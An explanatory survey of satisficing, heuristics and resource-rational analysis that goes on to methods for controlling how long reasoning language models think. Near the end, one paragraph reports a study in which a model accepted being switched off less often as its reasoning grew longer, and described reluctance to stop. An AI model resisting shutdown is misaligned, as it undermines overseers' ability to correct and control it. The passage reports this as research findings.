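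Aspiration levels rise with experience when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so a search can still end even if the initial level was unrealistically high. A more persistent agent looks for new options before it lowers its standards. Simon accepted that one could calculate the best degree of persistence if payoffs and search costs were measurable in the same units, but he objected that people generally don't know these costs.

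### The best threshold

In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers. That price equals the expected value of rejecting today's offer and acting optimally afterward.

Suppose that offers are equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and that waiting for each one costs $2,000. If the seller's threshold is z, in thousands of dollars, the next offer exceeds it by an average of (300 − z)²/200, counting lower offers as zero. The best threshold makes this gain equal to the cost of waiting:

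(300 − z)²/200 = 2

The solution is $280,000. The next offer has a 20% chance of exceeding this, by an average of $10,000, so waiting for it gains $2,000 on average, which equals the cost of waiting. A seller with this threshold on average receives five offers and accepts $290,000, which leaves $280,000 after the cost of waiting. The optimal policy is therefore to satisfice, with an aspiration level of $280,000.

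With a deadline, the best policy still uses a threshold, but the threshold falls as fewer offers remain. If the seller must accept the final offer and can't return to an earlier one, the best threshold is about $265,700 with three offers still to come, $259,500 with two and $248,000 with one. The calculation works backwards from the final offer, as it does from the end of a metalevel decision process.

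*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reports that thresholds are optimal in many search problems. In one, a seller knows how many offers will come and can rank those seen so far, but knows nothing about their distribution. To have the best chance of getting the highest offer, the seller should let the first 37% pass and then take the first offer that beats them all.

An observer who sees a seller stop at $280,000 can't tell whether the seller is optimizing or satisficing. The two approaches differ in how the seller sets the threshold. An optimizer needs the distribution of future offers to calculate it, while Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. The table compares average net prices in the market the seller expected and in a weaker one.

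| Seller's policy | Offers of $200,000 to $300,000 | Offers of $150,000 to $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for the actual offers | $280,000 | $230,000 |
| Fixed threshold of $280,000 | $280,000 | Never sells |
| Start at $295,000 and cut by $5,000 after each rejection | $276,200 | $206,200 |

The adjusting seller loses less than $4,000 in the expected market and still sells in the weaker one. A fixed threshold, like the universal program's aspiration level, can be badly wrong if conditions aren't what the designer assumed. But the adjusting seller also needs a starting price and a size for the cuts. Starting at $320,000 in the expected market would waste five more offers and reduce the average net price to $266,200.

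Used car dealers set prices in much this way. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all the dealers in an online market started high and lowered the price at fixed intervals until the car sold. A dealer sometimes offered two almost identical cars at different prices because one had been on sale longer. Dealers in densely populated areas waited less time before each cut, which suggests that they had adapted the rule to local conditions.

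### Ignoring information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules, or heuristics, can be more accurate than complex methods even when information and computation are free. Artinger and colleagues limit this claim to situations of uncertainty, in which nobody can list everything that might happen. When the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities and can do the calculation, optimizing is better.

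Take-the-best is a heuristic for choosing between two options. To guess which of two houses is worth more, the agent first compares them on the feature that has been the most reliable guide in the past, such as location. If they differ, it picks the house with the better location and ignores the other features. If they don't, it moves on to the next most reliable feature. On 20 data sets, on subjects from school dropout rates to property prices, take-the-best predicted new cases better than multiple regression did, although regression fitted the known cases better.

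A statistical identity explains how this can happen. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the amount by which a method is wrong on average over many samples of data. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Suppose a simple rule uses no data and is always off by 3, so its squared error, excluding noise, is 9. A complex method has no bias but has a variance of 160/n when fitted to n examples. With 10 examples its squared error is 16, so the simple rule is better. With 40 examples its squared error is 4, so the complex method is better.

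Simple rules can also have very little bias. If three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two combined, and the second outweighs the third, so take-the-best always makes the same choice as adding up the weighted features. In half of 51 real data sets, choosing by the first feature that differed gave the same result as a linear model in 90% of comparisons.

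These results don't contradict Good's proof that free information never has a negative expected value. The proof applies to an agent that already has a probability for every possibility and updates it correctly. A regression has to estimate its weights, and with few examples those estimates partly reflect chance. In a test on 63 data sets, the advantage of heuristics disappeared as the number of examples grew. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore strongest when an agent has little experience of a task.

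### Deriving heuristics from their costs

Researchers usually find heuristics by watching people make decisions. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to derive them instead. The best heuristic for a situation is

h* = argmax over heuristics h that the brain can run of [ E(utility of the result) − E(cost of running h) ]

A person who thinks longer about a decision gives up the value of whatever else they could have done with the same time and attention. Taking that loss into account when deciding how long to think applies bounded optimality to the human brain, one decision at a time.

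The economist George Stigler had modeled a similar trade-off in 1961, in which shoppers weigh the time and effort of visiting another store against the money they might save. Working out the best search could require each shopper to solve a difficult optimization problem. Lieder and Griffiths count the time and effort of thinking as well as of gathering information, and they don't assume that people solve the optimization problem. They propose that people already have good heuristics for most decisions, through evolution, childhood development and learning, and only have to use one.

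To apply the theory, researchers specify a task, the mental operations available and the time or effort each one takes. They derive the best strategy, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two differ.

Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes a program that derives strategies automatically. In one task, a person chooses among several bets whose payoffs depend on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Payoffs go up to $0.25, looking at each payoff costs the equivalent of $0.01, and one color is much more likely than the others. The program found that the best strategy is to look only at payoffs for the likeliest color and take the first bet that pays at least $0.16. This strategy combines Simon's aspiration level with Gigerenzer's reliance on a single feature.

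The house seller's formula gives a similar threshold. If all payoffs up to $0.25 are equally likely and the most likely color is certain to be drawn, the best threshold is about $0.18.

Researchers had not given the program this strategy or described it before. In a later experiment, people often used it in the situations where the program recommended it. The program correctly predicted the most common strategy in each of four versions of the task. Even so, Lieder estimates that people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

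### Experiments on people

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested satisficing more directly. They asked people to choose among sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions, so finding each option's value took some work. Most people examined the options one by one and stopped when they found one above a certain level. The table gives the estimated levels.

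| Number of options | Three operations per option | Seven operations per option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

People settled for less when the arithmetic was harder. An optimal searcher would do the same, because each additional option takes more effort to evaluate. But people also held out for more when there were more options, which an optimal searcher wouldn't do. If earlier options remain available and each new one takes the same effort to evaluate, the best stopping threshold is the same for 10 options as for 40.

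In 2022, supporters of resource-rational analysis published four online experiments on planning. In the first, 95 people moved a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web. Each location held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which people could reveal by clicking the location and waiting three seconds. They could click only locations next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. The researchers treated each click as a computation in a metalevel decision process and calculated the best policy.

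The best policy usually explores the route that looks most promising so far. People did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. Per round, they earned 4.94 points more than random clicking would have and 0.92 less than the best policy could have earned with the same number of clicks.

People's stopping decisions fit neither theory perfectly. An agent with a fixed aspiration level stops when its best route is good enough, however good the alternatives look. The optimal policy depends more on how much better the best route is than the second best. People considered both the quality of the best route and its lead over the second best, but gave the lead much less weight than they should have.

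In the second experiment, 298 people planned routes through webs where the largest gains and losses were at the beginning of each route, at the end, or anywhere along it. The best order of search differed in each case, and people changed their order accordingly. No single standard search method, such as always following one route to its end, could explain all three patterns.

### Can the theory be wrong?

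Critics object that a researcher can make almost any behavior look optimal by choosing the right penalties for computation after seeing the behavior. In the third planning experiment, people could click on locations in any order. When large payoffs were equally likely everywhere, people searched forward from the starting location more consistently than the optimal policy did. They clicked next to an already revealed location 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the policy. The researchers then added a preference for forward search to their model, fitted its strength to the data, and suggested that searching in other orders takes more mental effort. The model's predictions improved, but the experiment didn't measure that effort separately.

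Testing a model on data not used to fit it reduces this problem. In the first planning experiment, the researchers left some rounds out when fitting the models, then predicted each person's clicks in those rounds. The optimal model had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, while the heuristic models had between three and nine. The optimal model predicted the clicks better overall, although it was the better fit for 45 people and some version of the rule "explore the best route so far" was the better fit for 41.

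Lieder and Griffiths also reply that their theory is a method for building models, not a claim that people are optimal. Researchers should base a model's penalties for computation on evidence about the brain and may stop revising them once they are realistic, even if people still do worse than the model. This limits how freely researchers can adjust the penalties, but it also makes a failed prediction evidence against one model rather than against the method.

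Some behavior is hard to explain as saving effort, however much effort we assume thinking takes. In one experiment, people lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes. They reported that the single box felt heavier than all three. Saving effort might explain why someone adjusts a judgment too little, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would adjust it in the wrong direction.

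Another objection is that the theory doesn't explain how a mind finds its best strategy. Saying that evolution found it is not enough, because Rich and colleagues proved that finding a suitable set of rules is intractable in general. Lieder and Griffiths accept that the processes that shape the mind are limited too. They therefore define a weaker standard, the best heuristic given the information that evolution and experience have provided, and expect people to meet even this only approximately.

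Lieder offers a partial explanation based on learning. In his model, people learn to predict from a problem's features how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, then choose the one with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for the time. In experiments, people who at first thought too little or too much for the task learned to adjust in the right direction.

This explains how people could choose among strategies they already have. Lieder and his colleagues have also modeled how people discover new ones through trial and error, but the speed of this learning remains a puzzle. The spider's web has only 17 locations, including the start, but the metalevel problem has more than four billion possible states. People still planned well after a few practice rounds.

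## How language models control and spend their reasoning

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers.

Reasoning tokens take time and computation, so they are a form of deliberation. Letting a model write more of them is one kind of test-time scaling, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines as improving a model's performance with extra computation while its parameters stay fixed. A graph of accuracy against the number of reasoning tokens is a performance profile. According to *s1* (2025), these curves eventually flatten, unless the model fills its context window first.

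### Subtracting the cost of reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of reasoning z earns

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The constant γ is the penalty per token. The table shows some possible chains with γ = 0.005.

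| Question | Chance of correct answer without reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Chance after reasoning | Benefit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 300 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |

The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. The training program keeps those that score above the average for that question, trains the model on them, and repeats with the improved model.

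This differs from the classical formula in two ways. First, Russell and Wefald's agent has to estimate the value of a computation before running it, while the training program has the correct answer and can measure the benefit afterwards. The model has to learn from these examples when reasoning is likely to be useful. Second, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as a small benefit here, even though the model would probably have given that answer anyway. In the classical formula, a computation that doesn't change the agent's choice has no benefit.

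The training program also compares each chain only with others for the same question. In the example, it would keep the 20-token chain for the easy question, even though that chain's reward is negative and answering immediately would have been better. The method therefore trains the model to reason briefly on easy questions, but it can train it to skip reasoning only if one of the four chains is almost empty.

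De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning chains that lead to the correct answer, regardless of length.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Reasoning tokens, 3B | Accuracy, 8B | Reasoning tokens, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
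| Answer immediately | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
| Reason, with examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Reward minus cost | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy between the last two rows are within the margin of error, but the reductions in tokens are not. The reductions were also larger where reasoning was less useful. The smaller model's chains were up to 50% shorter on questions it could already answer without reasoning.

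A fixed price per token can still discourage long reasoning on hard questions, where it is most useful. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the "efficiency tax." They give correct answers a bonus for brevity that depends on how often the original model solved the question. If a reasoning chain has T tokens, and the original model averaged τ tokens on the question, the bonus is proportional to

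e^(−α × T/τ)

where α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate. If the original model always solved the question, doubling the length of the chain from τ to 2τ cuts this factor from 0.41 to 0.17. If it succeeded only 10% of the time, the factor falls only from 0.91 to 0.84.

After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 28% fewer tokens on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The share of problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 46% to 56%. Another method, LC-R1, cut tokens by 44% on the same problems but lowered the share solved by 10 percentage points. However, a model given standard training on the same practice problems as Shim and colleagues' model solved 58% and used 8,473 tokens per answer, while their model used 10,236. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra practice rather than the new reward.

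### Interrupting the reasoning at random

Standard training gives a model a large token limit and rewards it only for its final answer. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the attempt counts as wrong. A model trained this way resembles a contract algorithm.

To get an interruptible model, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train with a stochastic deadline. They cut off each chain of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and make the model answer from what it has written so far. If P(b) is the probability of a deadline at b tokens, the reward for the chain is

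Σ P(b) × (score of the answer after b tokens)

This is how Russell and Subramanian value a program when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose one chain reaches the correct answer after 3,000 tokens and another after 7,000. Under standard training, both receive a reward of 1. If the four deadlines are equally likely, the first receives 0.75 and the second 0.25. If the probability of a deadline is proportional to its length, they receive 0.9 and 0.4, because missing the short deadlines lowers the reward less.

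The method also shows which part of a chain of reasoning was useful. If the answer is wrong at 2,000 tokens and correct from 4,000 onward, the training program can credit the tokens in between.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. It was more accurate at every token budget, including the full 8,000 tokens, than a model with standard training. It also reasoned more briefly, although its training did not penalize length. When they added a length penalty to standard training instead, accuracy fell and training became unstable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest gain in accuracy was about 5 percentage points.

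Random deadlines explain only part of this gain. Qi and colleagues also trained the model separately to state an answer from unfinished reasoning, and used a less noisy method of estimating which tokens to credit. A version with these two changes but no random deadlines still beat standard training at every budget.

With such a model, an online service could cut requests short when busy and let them run longer otherwise. The user doesn't have to choose a budget in advance, because the model can resume from where it stopped. No work is lost, so the doubling schedules for contract algorithms are unnecessary.

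Qi and colleagues argue that accuracy rises steadily with more reasoning, but they assume that the model always picks the best answer it has written. Unlike a path search, a language model usually has no score for comparing its answers, so it may abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

### A separate controller

In the methods described so far, the model that does the reasoning also decides when to stop. A separate program can instead watch the reasoning and decide when to stop it, as in Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring.

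*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 4 billion parameters as the controller. At the end of a paragraph, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses whether the reasoning model should continue as before, write more concisely, skip unnecessary steps, or finish and answer. Training changes only the controller, not the reasoning model.

In training, a wrong answer gets a reward of −1. A correct answer gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, depending on how short it is compared with other correct attempts at the same problem. If the correct attempts take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they get 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Wrong answers get no bonus, so stopping early is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to be correct. With these rewards, the controller should choose the shortest attempt over the longest as long as the added risk of a wrong answer is below 20%.

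The choice of bonus therefore matters a great deal. With a maximum bonus of 1, the acceptable risk in this example would be one in three. When Wen and colleagues trained a controller with that bonus, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 31%, compared with 57% with the standard bonus and 50% without a controller. Only one of the five reward combinations they tried improved accuracy on all five benchmarks.

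With that combination, the controller cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 53% on average over seven benchmarks and raised its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It also worked on models it had not seen in training. Qwen3-14B's output fell by 50% and its accuracy rose by 2.9 points. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, output fell by 46% on four benchmarks with almost no change in average accuracy. These token counts exclude the controller's own computation, but Wen and colleagues report that the total time to an answer also fell.

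They then used five much more capable models as the controller, without training them for the task. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, all five lowered the reasoning model's accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna cut the output by 54%, but accuracy fell from 85% to 76%. The small controller had a similar fault before training. On the hardest problems, it chose a more concise style 87% of the time and let the reasoning continue less than 1% of the time, compared with 77% after training. The five more capable models did better on a set of difficult science questions, where four of them raised accuracy.

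### Controlling a longer project

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, apply the same separation to tasks that take hundreds of model calls, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. In their Meta-Reasoning Agent, workers do the task and a controller decides what they should do next. The controller works in a cycle:

1. It assesses the workers' latest results and updates a short summary of progress.
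2. It proposes several possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget is left.
3. It evaluates which proposal is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It sends the chosen work to one or more workers with the earlier results they need, or stops and submits an answer.

The third step is a value-of-computation judgment, which the controller makes in words without calculating a number. The controller's own calls count toward the budget, just as metareasoning does in a bounded-optimal program.

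Dahal and colleagues compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a system that used the same workers but chose each step in a single call, based on the full history of the run. They tested both systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on four benchmarks, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons at the largest budget. The average gain on each benchmark was about 4 percentage points, but some differences were very small, and one benchmark had only 30 problems.

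On the program-rebuilding task, the results depended on the budget.

| Model and system | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Meta-Reasoning Agent | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Opus 4.8, direct control | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Meta-Reasoning Agent | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.5, direct control | about 64% | 63.7% |

With 400 calls, the controller used calls that the Opus workers needed, but with 1,200, its choices made up for the calls it used. Horvitz and Breese's analysis of metareasoning predicts this kind of result.

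Part of the difference at 1,200 calls comes from direct control stopping too soon. With GPT-5.5, it used only about 18% of its allowance. But with Opus 4.8, it doubled its calls as the budget grew and gained less than 3 percentage points, so it also chose its later steps less well. The experiment can't show which part of the new design matters most, because the two systems differ in memory, summaries and steps all at once. An equal number of calls also doesn't mean equal computation, since some calls are much longer than others.

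### Sharing a budget among questions

A language model with one token budget for a set of questions faces the same problem as Dean and Boddy's robot with several parts on the belt. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a bag's weight limit. The token budget is the weight limit, the tokens an answer takes are its weight, and the points it earns are its value.

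The problem is harder than packing a bag for three reasons. The model can choose among several levels of effort for each question, including none. The number of tokens an answer will take and whether it will be correct are unknown in advance. And in this version, the model has to take the questions in order and can't return to an earlier one.

Suppose the budget is 512 tokens and the questions come in this order:

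| Question | Tokens needed | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 450 | 40% |
| Second | 300 | 80% |
| Third | 200 | 95% |

A model that starts with the first question has 62 tokens left for the other two, and its expected number of correct answers is 0.4. Skipping the first question lets it answer the other two with 500 tokens and raises the expected number to 1.75. Attempting the first question uses tokens that could have produced correct answers to the others, so no fixed penalty per token can represent the loss.

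Zhao and colleagues first train a model to predict, before it answers a question, whether the answer will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or whether it should skip the question. They label a question for skipping if the model repeatedly fails to solve it. They then train the model with reinforcement learning on sets of three questions, where it gets a point for each correct answer whose length it also predicted correctly. Skipping earns no points directly but saves tokens for later questions.

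The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given 512 tokens for three mathematics problems, the original model solved an average of 0.55 problems when the easiest came first and 0.15 when the hardest did. The trained model solved 1.08 and 0.93, so the order mattered much less. The best alternative method for the same model solved 0.18 with the hardest problem first.

Predicting the length helped only when the budget was tight. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version only to answer correctly, without predictions. With the hardest problem first, it solved 0.68 problems with 512 tokens, fewer than the full method's 0.93. With 1,024 tokens, it solved 1.19, slightly more than the full method's 1.12.

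### What models do without special training

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single token budget. The models could see every question and its point value, and could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them. There were 50 exams of each length.

The researchers tested seven models. They ran five open-weight models themselves, two from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series and three from the Qwen3 series, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and Pro. The results may not apply to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which the researchers didn't test.

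Coverage in the table is the share of questions a model seriously worked on, meaning it wrote at least 200 tokens about the question or returned to it at least once. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, five open-weight models | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Coverage, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64% | 45% | 23% |
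| Coverage, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 64% | 48% | 29% |
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones. Point values made almost no difference. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect was weaker in longer exams, where planning would have mattered most. Fan and colleagues infer that hard questions get more tokens because the models keep going once they are stuck, not because they decide beforehand that those questions deserve more effort.

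A model that works in order could still do well if the first questions were the best ones to answer. To check this, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with a budget of about 41,000 tokens, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They ranked the questions by points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, 59% of the questions that the models worked on were among the best choices, the same share as random selection would give. The models also used 32% of their tokens on questions that they couldn't solve even with that budget.

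Asking the models to plan their token use raised the open-weight models' coverage of 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. They spread their tokens more evenly but gave no more weight to point values. Planning had little effect on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, whose coverage went from 29% to 27%.

Fan and colleagues also made the easy questions worth more points and put the hardest ones first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked roughly in order, and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. The scores of most of the open-weight models dropped only a little. Qwen3-32B even tended slightly to start with later questions.

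A simple alternative is to divide the budget equally and give the model each question separately. Compared with this, models that allocated the budget themselves scored 2.6 percentage points higher on 5-question exams, about the same on 10-question exams and 5 points lower on 20-question exams, where all seven models did worse. A model that sees one question at a time also isn't distracted by the others, so poor allocation may not explain the whole difference.

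### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can waste tokens, and it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this second effect. They tested nine models, all now superseded, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

One task is to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when the researchers asked for long reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the question contained irrelevant code. It often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probability statements and improved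 with longer reasoning when the question contained code.

In another version, the question resembled a famous puzzle but asked something trivial. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the puzzle and tried to solve it instead of answering the question. Adding more distractions raised o3's accuracy, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognize.

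A third task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. When it reasoned briefly, its answers resembled those of Gigerenzer's take-the-best heuristic. When the prompt included eight or 16 students with known grades, longer reasoning did not worsen most models' predictions.

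Gema and colleagues used two methods to measure how reasoning length affects accuracy. They asked for different amounts of reasoning, and they also asked each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Accuracy often fell more with the second method. On the counting task with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it hardly changed when the researchers varied the amount of reasoning they asked for. The second method is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. This also applies to the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell consistently only with the second method.

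These declines did not appear on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about behavior that matters for safety. One set tests whether the model objects to being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning got longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. With no reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference about this. With long reasoning, it often described a reluctance to stop but also questioned whether the reluctance was real. Acceptance rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Most results on the other sets were flat or too noisy to interpret.

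These are answers to multiple-choice questions, not actions, and one clear decline among so many combinations of models and questions doesn't establish a general trend. But a safety test that uses only short reasoning would have missed that decline.

Later experiments support part of this view. In Wen and colleagues' tests, several models became more accurate when a controller cut their reasoning in half. Dahal and colleagues' agent did worse than direct control on chess problems, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that repeated checking had unsettled answers that were already correct.

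The same experiments show that reducing reasoning can also hurt performance. Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the AIME 2024 problems with normal reasoning, 67% with Wen and colleagues' controller and only 23% with no reasoning. Dahal and colleagues' agent was still improving at its largest budget. Longer reasoning seems most likely to do harm when a question is easy or contains misleading details, or when the model has already found the answer.

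### Which classical assumptions hold

Average accuracy usually shows diminishing returns, as the classical stopping rules require. But a single answer is either right or wrong, so it behaves more like the search that jumps from no answer to a perfect one. Monitoring each run of that search worked much better than fixing a stopping time in advance. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the same is true of language models.

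The robot could detect when its search had succeeded, but a language model has to judge whether its answer is correct, and it can judge poorly. Dahal and colleagues measured how often correct answers ranked above incorrect ones. On mathematical proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers ranked the correct one higher 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. For GPT-5.5 on another benchmark, the two were almost equally accurate. Hansen and Zilberstein's optimal monitoring policies assume that the program can observe quality directly, so they are at best approximations for language models.

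Dean and Boddy's assumption that more computation never makes a response worse fails on some tasks. The usual remedy is to keep the best answer found so far, but this requires judging the quality of each answer. A developer who can't rely on those judgments has a reason to limit reasoning on easy questions even if tokens are free.

The assumption that an agent will divide its effort sensibly fails for the models Fan and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that training can correct this, at least for a small model given three questions. Until models are trained this way, a developer with many questions and one token budget may do better to split the tokens equally among the questions than to let the model divide them.

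## How the form of a limit changes what a system does

A designer who wants a general AI system to deliberate less than it could must choose how to limit it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two traditions in game theory. Ariel Rubinstein's models penalize an agent for computation, while Abraham Neyman's cap how much it can compute but don't penalize it. A designer can also interrupt the system at random times, or tell it to stop once its answer is good enough. These four limits can lead to similar behavior on one problem and very different behavior on another.

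### Four limits on the same system

Suppose the quality of a system's answer after t seconds is again 1 − e^(−0.5t), and the designer wants the system to stop after about two seconds, when the quality is 0.63.

The simplest limit is a hard cap, such as two seconds. The cap gives the system no reason to stop early, so, as with any known deadline, it does best to use all the time it has, even if the last half second adds almost nothing. The designer needs only a clock to enforce the cap, but needs the performance profile to predict the quality of the answers.

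With a penalty of c per second, the system stops when the benefit of computing a little longer falls below the penalty, at t = 2 × ln(0.5/c). A penalty of 0.184 makes it stop after two seconds. Stopping early is now worthwhile on problems where computation helps less. But the designer must express the penalty in the same units as the system's utility, and the stopping time depends on the stakes. If a decision is worth 100 times as much as usual, the system runs for 11.2 seconds under the same penalty.

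Random interruptions work differently depending on whether the system gets a warning. Suppose they come after two seconds on average and are equally likely at every instant. If a signal gives the system time to act, it should keep an answer ready and continue until the signal comes. Its average quality is 0.50, and in 14% of runs it could deliberate for more than four seconds. Without a signal, a system that hasn't acted by the interruption gets nothing. Acting at time t is then worth

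e^(−0.5t) × (1 − e^(−0.5t))

which is highest after 1.4 seconds, with a value of 0.25. Unannounced interruptions therefore do give the system a reason to stop early. The designer can schedule interruptions without knowing the profile, but can't guarantee a maximum running time this way.

A system with an aspiration level of 0.63 stops as soon as the quality of its answer reaches 0.63. The designer doesn't need to know how long this will take, but the system needs a reliable measure of quality, and the level must be attainable.

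The table shows the running time and quality under each limit if the system progresses more slowly, as on a harder problem, or faster, as with better hardware. Interruptions come with a warning, and the figures for them are averages.

| Limit | Progress a quarter as fast | Original progress | Progress four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 s | 2 s, 0.22 | 2 s, 0.63 | 2 s, 0.98 |
| Price of 0.184 per second | 0 s, 0 | 2 s, 0.63 | 1.2 s, 0.91 |
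| Random interruption | 2 s, 0.20 | 2 s, 0.50 | 2 s, 0.80 |
| Aspiration level of 0.63 | 8 s, 0.63 | 2 s, 0.63 | 0.5 s, 0.63 |

On the harder problem, the system with a time penalty doesn't compute at all, because even the first instant of computation would lose more to the penalty than it gains in quality. The system with an aspiration level computes for four times as long, and it would never stop if the best attainable quality were 0.60. A designer can prevent this by adding a cap on computation time.

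### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

On hardware four times as fast, a two-second cap allows as much computation as eight seconds on the original hardware. If speed doubled every two years, the same cap would allow 64 seconds' worth after ten years. A cap on seconds also doesn't limit how many processors the system can use.

The designer could instead cap the number of operations. Faster hardware then only makes the system finish sooner, but an algorithm that makes four times as much progress per operation still raises the quality from 0.63 to 0.98. Neither kind of cap counts work that the system did on earlier decisions and stored. A designer who wants to keep quality fixed must therefore remeasure the profile after each improvement and lower the cap to match.

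### The shadow price of a cap

The shadow price of a limited resource is the gain in the agent's objective from one more unit of it. For a cap of T seconds, the system chooses t to maximize 1 − e^(−0.5t), with t no greater than T. The standard method for such problems adds a term for the limit, with a multiplier λ:

1 − e^(−0.5t) + λ × (T − t)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

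λ = 0.5 × e^(−0.5t)

Quality always rises with time, so the system uses its whole allowance and t equals T. With a two-second cap, the shadow price λ is 0.5 × e^(−1), or about 0.18 per second. This is how fast quality is rising when the cap takes effect. A full extra second would add only 0.14, because returns diminish.

Now suppose the system can rent extra computing time at a cost of 0.05 per second. It should continue until its marginal gain falls to 0.05 per second, after 4.6 seconds in total. The quality is then 0.90, and subtracting 0.13 for the rented time leaves 0.77, compared with 0.63 under the cap. If the extra time cost more than 0.18 per second, the system would do better without it.

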